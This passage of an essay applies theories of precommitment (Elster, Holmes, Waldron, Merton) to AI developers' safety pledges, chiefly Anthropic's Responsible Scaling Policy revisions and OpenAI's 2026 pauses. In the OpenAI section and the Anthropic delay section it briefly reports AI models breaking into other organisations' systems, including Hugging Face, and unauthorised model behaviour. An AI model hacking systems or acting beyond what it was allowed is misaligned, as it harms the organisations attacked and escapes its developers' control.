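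The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip helped to change Elster's mind. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Seip's comment that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

The first French constitution illustrates Seip's point. In 1789 Louis XVI twice moved troops in ways that threatened the assembly drafting it. The 1791 text barred him from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king took no part in that decision. As Elster points out, his veto under the constitution did not extend to the constitution itself.

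According to Elster, framers differ from Ulysses in two ways even when they write limits that apply to everyone. The majority binds the minority, and the present generation binds later ones. Suppose 51 per cent of an assembly want strong property rights but fear that most of the population will soon disagree. They can use their slim majority to require 67 per cent for any repeal. Framers elected by a small, wealthy electorate have a similar motive if they expect poorer people to gain the vote.

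Elster leaves lasting changes of preference out of his discussion of constitutions because he thinks they have no constitutional counterpart. Yet the 51 per cent fear something very like such a change. The Russian nobleman Pyotr tied up his estates because he expected his own politics to change, and these framers expect the same of their country. But many of the people whose views they fear are not yet voters, or not yet born.

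Some cases come close to self-binding. In 1989–90 the Hungarian assembly created a court with the power to strike down the assembly's own laws. In 1992 the Czech parliament barred the government from running the central bank. Since the government came from the parliamentary majority, that majority was limiting itself.

*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) draws a distinction that helps to sort such cases. Suppose a devout government writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. This makes the ban hard for the government to repeal, but it never wanted to do so, and the ban restricts only shopkeepers. A government that instead writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms resembles the novelist, unlike the first, because it gives up something it would otherwise be tempted to do.

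Politicians can also present one motive while acting on another. A Norwegian party proposed a constitutional amendment to reserve part of the country's oil income for pensions. The party said it wanted to protect future generations, but Elster thinks it cared more about winning older people's votes.

### Whether the ropes hold

Elster also doubts whether a constitution can bind a society at all. A person can hand her money to a bank that will refuse to give it back, but a society has no outside party to hold it to its commitments, except international bodies with real powers of enforcement. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses.

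Sánchez-Cuenca answers that rules hold only as long as people expect them to. He also notes that whatever makes a commitment hard to break usually makes it hard to adopt. In 1985 the US Congress managed to pass a law requiring a balanced budget by 1991. But the law exempted some important programmes, Congress could change the schedule of cuts, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

In the experiments on restrictions, people came to think better of a limit mainly when they believed it was certain or final. If citizens believe that the next parliament can repeal a rule, they have less reason to adapt their preferences to it. They may even react against it. Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, wanted it to be easy to amend. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should not tie up, because the restraint might enrage them. His insulting comparison describes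 reactance in a whole nation, but it is not evidence that this occurs.

Rothwell thinks Elster retracted too much. She argues that both of his doubts assume a commitment is real only if the agent imposes it on itself, and that people can have commitments they never chose. If she is right, a constitution might commit later generations without their consent. But that would not show that the constitution serves any aim they ever had.

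### Rules that make a group able to decide

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes gave the best-known defence of constitutional self-binding in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. According to Kis's summary in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Holmes answers that individuals cannot act as a group until they have settled how to decide things. If they could reopen the voting rules at every vote, they would never decide anything else. By making the procedure hard to change, the framers enable later generations to govern themselves.

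Holmes also argues that limits can increase a ruler's power. In a review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, published under the same title, St. John reports that Holmes draws on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French defender of absolute monarchy. Bodin advised the king to stop trying to save souls and punish heretics, because this provoked rebellion and weakened him. Holmes applies the same reasoning to a democratic people.

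Public borrowing is a more modern example. A government can borrow at lower interest rates if it can credibly promise to repay. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (Holmes 2012) describes this as a government binding itself partly to become a Siren, luring money out of lenders' pockets.

By then Holmes no longer thought Ulysses was a good model. Ulysses was already captain of an obedient crew when he ordered them to tie him up. A scattered population cannot give an order until some rule determines who belongs to it and how to count their views.

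This makes a founding rule hard to judge. The novelist could compare her life under the agreement with what she wanted on the day she signed. If Holmes is right, a people has no collective preference before its first decision procedure exists, so there is no original group aim for the rule to serve or alter, only the aims of individuals, who may have wanted different things. Rules that an established group adopts later, such as a borrowing limit, are easier to judge because by then the group has a recognised way of stating its purpose.

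### Citizens who disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that groups need procedures but denies that adopting one is precommitment. *Precommitment and Disagreement* (Waldron 1998) is the main statement of his position, and Kis sets out the argument. A voting procedure allows whatever decision the voters reach, whereas Ulysses wanted to prevent one particular act. A bill of rights that judges enforce is more like Ulysses's ropes, since it blocks particular laws. Waldron's main objections are to this kind of rule.

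Ulysses is one man whose judgement has temporarily failed when he begs for release. But members of a parliament who want to pass a law that the constitution forbids may be calm and may sincerely disagree with the framers about what justice requires. The earlier and later majorities differ only in how many people held each view. Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier one as the community's true opinion and the later one as a lapse. He thinks a delay would be enough to deal with real outbreaks of panic.

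He adds that the crew had exact orders, while judges have to interpret abstract principles that people also disagree about. So a court that strikes down a law is using its own judgement, not merely carrying out instructions.

Kis replies that these objections would also apply to representative government, which Waldron regards as self-government. Elected representatives are a small group who may disagree with most citizens and who use their own judgement instead of following instructions. Kis suggests that citizens can have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure even if none of them expects to be irrational, because one procedure may be more likely than another to reach correct decisions.

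That is a good argument for courts and parliaments, provided that the procedure does produce better decisions. But it gives up the idea that the earlier group was sober and the later one drunk. An example from Elster supports Waldron. In 1991, hostility to the Turkish minority was strong in Bulgaria, including among the majority in the assembly writing the constitution. The resulting constitution protected minorities less than any other new one in Eastern Europe, and Elster attributes much of the protection it did contain to pressure from the Council of Europe. He concludes that framers may guard against sudden passions but can't be expected to guard against their permanent ones.

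It is hard to give a group's original preferences the same authority as an individual's. The novelist's original aim was at least her own, but a citizen who now opposes a constitutional rule may have opposed it from the start or been a child when others adopted it.

### Three ways a group's values can shift

Claims about changed values also have to treat groups differently from individuals. A person under a binding remains the same person, at least in the ordinary sense, but a group can come to favour different things because its members change their minds, because people join or leave, or because its procedures give some members more weight.

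Suppose the novelist belongs to an association of 100 writers, which votes by 60 to 40 to ban its members from paid journalism. Ten years later it votes again, and 75 per cent of the votes support the ban. The table shows three histories that would produce this result.

| What happened in between | Members for and against the ban | Votes for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 15 opponents changed their minds | 75 and 25 | 75 of 100 |
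| 20 opponents left, and nobody replaced them | 60 and 20 | 60 of 80 |
| Members who help to enforce the ban received a second vote, and all 60 supporters helped | 60 and 40 | 120 of 160 |

Only the case in which writers change their minds resembles what might happen to the novelist under her own agreement. If opponents leave or supporters gain votes, the association looks more committed to the ban, but this isn't adaptation, because no writer wants anything different. The association's stronger endorsement after living under the ban also doesn't show that the ban is self-confirming, since the people who would have rejected it have left or have less say.

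Procedures can also keep a rule in force after most members have turned against it. If repeal requires two thirds of the votes, 34 of the 100 writers are enough to preserve the ban. An outsider who inferred the association's values from its rules would then be wrong.

A researcher would have to ask the same people their views before and after the ban, including those who had left, and count each person once to separate these histories. The answer also affects what the association should do to protect its original purpose. It can offset departures by recruiting writers who disagree with the ban, and undo the effect of extra votes by abolishing them. Neither measure would restore the old views of members who had changed their minds.

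Even when members change their minds, the 60 who voted for the ban and the 40 who voted against it are in different positions. The ban is imposed on the 40, so the experiments on unwelcome laws fit their situation better than they fit that of someone who binds herself. The 40 might come to approve of the ban because they cannot escape it, while the 60 already approved of it for a reason.

### Officials who come to value the rule

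Groups usually give the job of applying their rules to particular people, who may become attached to them. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described how this happens in his 1940 article *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules closely and makes their promotion and pensions depend on doing so. To make sure they comply, it encourages a stronger attachment to the rules than the work needs. In time the officials follow the rules for their own sake rather than for their original purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals.

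The result shows in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with the American explorer Richard Byrd in Antarctica. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled him ineligible because he had been out of the country on the American expedition.

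The same change would make the novelist refuse a trip that would improve her book. But the officials in Balchen's case may not have valued the residence rule for itself. They might have thought the ruling absurd but feared trouble if they made an exception, in which case they wanted to follow the rule because they wanted to keep their jobs. Merton supports his account with examples rather than measurements of officials' attitudes over time.

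He also asked whether bureaucracies change their staff or attract people who already like following rules. If they mainly attract such people, the organisation becomes more attached to its rules through recruitment, even if no official changes. Both may happen at once, because a department full of people who like rules will train newcomers to like them too.

### Evidence from divided Germany

*Endogenous Preferences*, a 1998 review by the economist Samuel Bowles, describes several ways institutions affect a population's preferences. Institutions affect how people interpret a situation, and rewards can crowd out the motives people already had. Institutions also affect which norms benefit the people who follow them, what kinds of work people do, and who passes on values to children. For example, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that people whose jobs let them direct their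 own work tended to value independence more, including in their children.

Findings like Kohn's may reflect reverse causation, since people who value independence may look for jobs that allow it. Likewise, if citizens of a country with a generous welfare state favour state support, they may have created the welfare state because they already held that view.

Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln addressed this with German data in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007). From 1945 to 1990, the state provided much more in the East than in the West. In 1997 and 2002, survey respondents in both parts of the reunited country said whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. People from the East favoured the state more, even when the researchers compared people with similar incomes and other characteristics.

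To deal with reverse causation, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln relied on the fact that the Allies drew the border. A stronger prior preference for communism among East Germans therefore does not explain why they got a communist state. The researchers also found that the gap was larger among older people, who had spent longer under communism, and that it narrowed between the two surveys. They estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear. The age difference and the narrowing both fit the idea that living under the system had changed people's views.

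In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann challenged the claim that the two populations had started out alike, showing that many social and economic differences along the later border existed before the war. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were not a random selection. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, part of the gap came from departures, as in the association that lost 20 opponents. Departures before 1961 alone would not explain why the gap narrowed after reunification, so people's views probably changed too, though how much is uncertain.

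The surveys don't show which kind of preference changed, either. East Germans were also more likely than West Germans to believe that social conditions determine how well a person does in life. Someone who believes this has a reason to want more state support, even if she cares about fairness and security just as much as a West German does.

The German case is also not one of self-binding, because occupying powers imposed the arrangement. That imposition helps rule out reverse causation, since groups that choose their own rules usually do so because many members already hold the values behind them. A better test would compare associations that narrowly adopted a rule with similar ones that narrowly rejected it, and would keep interviewing the members who left.

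## Whether binding limits change what AI developers want

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 but delayed its next model anyway in November. Perhaps it never felt bound by the promise, learned something that made the promise look like a mistake, or came to want something different.

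There are two ways a binding limit could change the aim it was meant to protect. Suppose an AI company's managers want to avoid building a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, so they adopt a rule against training beyond a certain level of ability without certain safeguards. After some years, they may care mainly about being able to show that they kept the rule, even when keeping it makes nobody safer. Or they may resent the rule, look for ways around it, and lose patience with the concern behind it.

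The worry that binding limits change what AI developers want is an extrapolation from research on individuals and officials. Writers on AI policy have argued that limits can give developers bad incentives, but that is a different claim, because an incentive can change what a company does without changing what its managers want.

### How firmly the limits bind

A company's own safety policy is the easiest limit to undo. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. By Elster's definition, such a policy is precommitment only if the company loses something by changing it, such as the trust of its staff.

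The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, but it involves other parties. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits. The White House announced dates for some of these in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

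A company can lobby against a law but cannot rewrite it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes them as requiring developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing those risks. If that description is right, these measures require a developer to have a framework but leave the developer to write it.

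State AI laws may not last either. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override them, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), though the framework was still a proposal in July.

Laurin and colleagues found that people accepted a restriction more readily when they thought it was certain. If companies respond the same way, managers would probably adapt most to settled law and resent limits they might still escape. But Laurin and colleagues asked individuals about traffic rules, and a company has lawyers, investors and rivals to consider.

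### What Anthropic promised and what it removed

The 2023 policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The policy therefore included a promise to pause if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

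Anthropic's policy had an exception, which the company later widened. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to bring on a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds.

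Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the language that implied a pause. It also turned some of Anthropic's own commitments, including protection against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

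Anthropic also changed its default for future safeguards. It had planned for strong safeguards that it could weaken if its rivals had weaker ones, but now plans for weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections and added regular reports on the risks from its models and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

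Anthropic said it had expected tests to show when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often unclear. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

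Anthropic had also hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but governments acted slowly. It doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic feared losing its place at the frontier, and therefore its ability to do safety research, if it slowed down and others did not.

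In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was largely giving up on hard commitments and had changed its requirements "when inconvenient". Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible warning to others, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the decision to go ahead would cause much less alarm. They also think that a company that believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation. On balance they still came to favour the change, because they prefer an honest account of a company's constraints to a promise it will not keep.

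### Why the pledge went

A developer can withdraw a promise to pause without changing what it wants. Suppose a company values a slowdown by the whole industry at 10, carrying on at the same pace as its rivals at 4, and pausing alone at 1. If *p* is the probability that its rivals would follow its pause, pausing is worth

10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

The developer should pause if *p* is above 1/3. If it thinks *p* is 0.5 when it makes the promise, pausing is worth 5.5 and the promise is sensible. If it later lowers its estimate to 0.1, pausing is worth only 1.9, so it withdraws.

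But suppose *p* stays at 0.5 and the company comes to value carrying on at 7. It withdraws in this case too, so an outside observer can't tell from the decision alone whether its beliefs or its values have changed. The two cases differ in how likely rivals must be to follow before the company would pause. This threshold stays at 1/3 if only its beliefs have changed, but rises to 2/3 if its values have.

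Anthropic's stated reasons are nearly all about beliefs. It says it had hoped that its response to a dangerous capability would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Losing confidence that it would is like a fall in *p*. But a company that had simply become more eager to continue would have good reason to give the same explanation.

The pledge was also weak to begin with. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and the wider exception of 2024 made its promises depend on what its rivals did. The pledge still had some force, because the exception was narrow for the first year and the policy led the company to build safeguards. But a weak pledge and lower expectations of other people are enough to explain the change without a shift in values, although they do not rule one out.

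Anthropic's behaviour after it removed the pledge provides some further evidence. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei called the delays costly.

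Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay. Version 3.1 had only clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. A company that had stopped caring about safety would have had little reason to wait, so the delay is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of February's decision.

The six-week delay is still weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted. It was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the original pledge. The company's beliefs about danger may also have changed over the summer, when AI models from several developers, including its own, broke into other organisations' systems. The delay may also have helped its reputation. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened that day.

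In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is closer to resolute choice than to precommitment, since it relies on the company's judgement when the time comes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he would recognise that moment and act on it.

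### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, apparently in response to particular events. In July it announced that its AI had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September the Associated Press reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The same month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

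According to the reports, OpenAI's restraint in these cases was a response to recent incidents and staff concerns rather than to a threshold it had fixed years before. One advantage of deciding case by case is that it is less likely to change what staff want, because they have no rule to become attached to or resent. But the restraint then depends on who is deciding and how alarming the latest incident was.

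By the end of the year, Anthropic, which had withdrawn a pledge to pause, and OpenAI, which was deciding case by case, had both delayed models. It is therefore hard to credit or blame the pledge for what Anthropic wanted. Both companies had rules, however, because OpenAI had adopted a broadly similar safety framework within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

### Four ways a limit might change a developer

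A rule might make a developer care more about safety. The best evidence is that Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards when it removed the pledge that had helped to produce them. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, Anthropic had developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to keep at least this level of protection whatever its rivals did.

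The gym members who kept exercising after their contracts ended behaved similarly, and the same doubts apply to Anthropic. It had already paid to develop the classifiers, and said that the safeguards' running costs were reasonable. Removing them would also have looked very bad. The company may have kept them for these reasons without caring any more about biological weapons than it did in 2023.

Merton's officials followed rules that no longer served their purpose, and developers could come to treat compliance the same way. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, separate from its own policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that it will submit one document for the law and another "for real". This suggests that a company can satisfy a legal requirement without putting its actual plans into the document. Such a case differs from the one Merton described because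 the staff would know which document mattered to them. Keeping the two documents separate might even help prevent compliance work from displacing the original aim.

An episode from 2024 counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff had come to value following their rules to the letter. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out what the model could do. If they had valued compliance above everything, they would have run worse tests on time. The company then lengthened the interval between tests to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but the change also shows how easily a company can revise a rule after failing to meet it.

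The newer public goals may carry more risk of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them, to launch ambitious research projects on security and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The accord's first deadlines, for hiring auditors and setting up teams, are also easier to check than whether the auditors find anything.

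A developer could also leave its rule in place and judge the evidence in a way that avoids triggering it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had this incentive under its old policy, because declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A motive could affect such judgements without anyone noticing. But the company also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models at this level, instead of relying only on its finding.

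The company was more cautious in biology, where it activated the ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether they were necessary. The reason is probably cost, since it could afford these safeguards but might not have been able to afford the next level. The same month, though, it amended the definition of ASL-3 security to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet. A company can avoid the constraints of its own rule this way just as well as by interpreting test results favourably.

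A similar judgement may be coming up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company's current threshold for AI research is progress at twice the rate of 2018 to 2024. Because the two figures have different baselines, whether the models have reached the threshold could be argued either way.

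None of this requires anyone's preferences to change. Managers who sincerely care about safety could persuade themselves that a model is below the rule's threshold because they don't want to face the consequences of crossing it. The rule would then no longer protect safety, even though the managers still cared about it.

Finally, a developer that resents a limit might try to have it repealed. Anthropic did repeal its own pledge, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for more regulation by law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that any federal bill should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state laws. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

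This is evidence against resentment in one company, but only weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others may also apply here. A law on testing would bind Anthropic too, but a company that already tests its models would have less to change than its rivals. Amodei's position is consistent with both a sincere wish for a collective limit and a preference for rules that burden competitors more.

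### Whether competition changes developers more

Developers without binding limits still face pressure from rivals, customers and investors, and this pressure might change what they want more than any rule would. A manager who has to release a model every few months may come to treat being first as the company's purpose. Safety, once the reason to be at the frontier, could then become a requirement to meet.

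The evidence that competition changes developers' decisions is better than the evidence that binding does. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for withdrawing its pledge, and it now makes some future safeguards depend on what those rivals do. Its plan for slowing recursive self-improvement follows the same pattern. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try 14 days while it is acting alone.

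Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is now offering to slow down to 85. If he is right about the danger, the policy is poor whatever its motive. But the gap between 14 days and 60 does not show that competition has changed Anthropic's values, because by the earlier calculation a company would do less alone than as part of a group even if its values had never changed.

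Competition could also shift a company's values by driving out the staff most worried about safety, much as departures changed the vote in the writers' association. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion and brought in new investors who may not share its founders' aims.

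However, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may give safety more weight within the company, though staff who were told to transfer may not care more about it.

Competition might even make developers more careful. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own hiring experience. Mowshowitz suggests that some candidates may mention the practice only to fit in, so rivals could misjudge how much it matters to recruits. In either case, rivals could copy the practice to attract staff without valuing it for itself.

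The two explanations also interact. A limit that only one company accepts makes it harder for that company to compete, and its managers may then blame the limit. If their commitment to safety faded, both the limit and the competition would be partly responsible. A limit that applied to every company would remove much of this pressure, which is a reason to expect managers to resent a law less than a promise their company made alone.

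### What data could decide

Researchers could start by asking developers' staff how sure they would need to be that rivals would follow before they would support a pause. If only their beliefs about rivals had changed, this threshold should stay about the same from year to year. A rise would suggest that staff had come to value slowing down less, or carrying on more, though researchers would also have to ask how dangerous they thought the models were, since that could also change the threshold. The survey would need to be anonymous, start before a new rule took effect, and keep following people who left.

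To find out whether compliance had replaced safety as a developer's goal, researchers could look at decisions in which the two conflicted, such as the choice in 2024 between testing on time and testing well. Internal records would show what staff argued for before they knew how the decision would look to outsiders. Anthropic's new procedure for informal questions about possible violations of its policy might also help. If staff increasingly ask whether something is allowed and stop asking whether it is dangerous, compliance may be replacing safety as their goal.

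Biased readings of evidence are easier to detect. A company could give its managers and outside experts the same test results, without telling the experts where the threshold lies. If the managers rated capabilities lower than the experts did, and the gap grew as the consequences of crossing a threshold became more serious for the company, those consequences would be the likely cause. Version 3.0 offers a rough natural experiment, because reaching the AI research threshold no longer implies a pause. If fear of the consequences had affected Anthropic's judgements, it should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed that threshold.

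To separate the effects of rules from those of competition, researchers would have to survey several companies over time about what they want. If strict rules change what developers want, their answers should shift after a company adopts one, and shift less at companies without one. If competition is responsible, answers should shift after a rival pulls ahead, whether or not the company has strict rules. Even good surveys might not settle the question, because there are few frontier developers and they often respond to the same events.

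Outsiders would also need access to records that companies normally keep private. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access similar to what employees have, but Mowshowitz says neither has fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.
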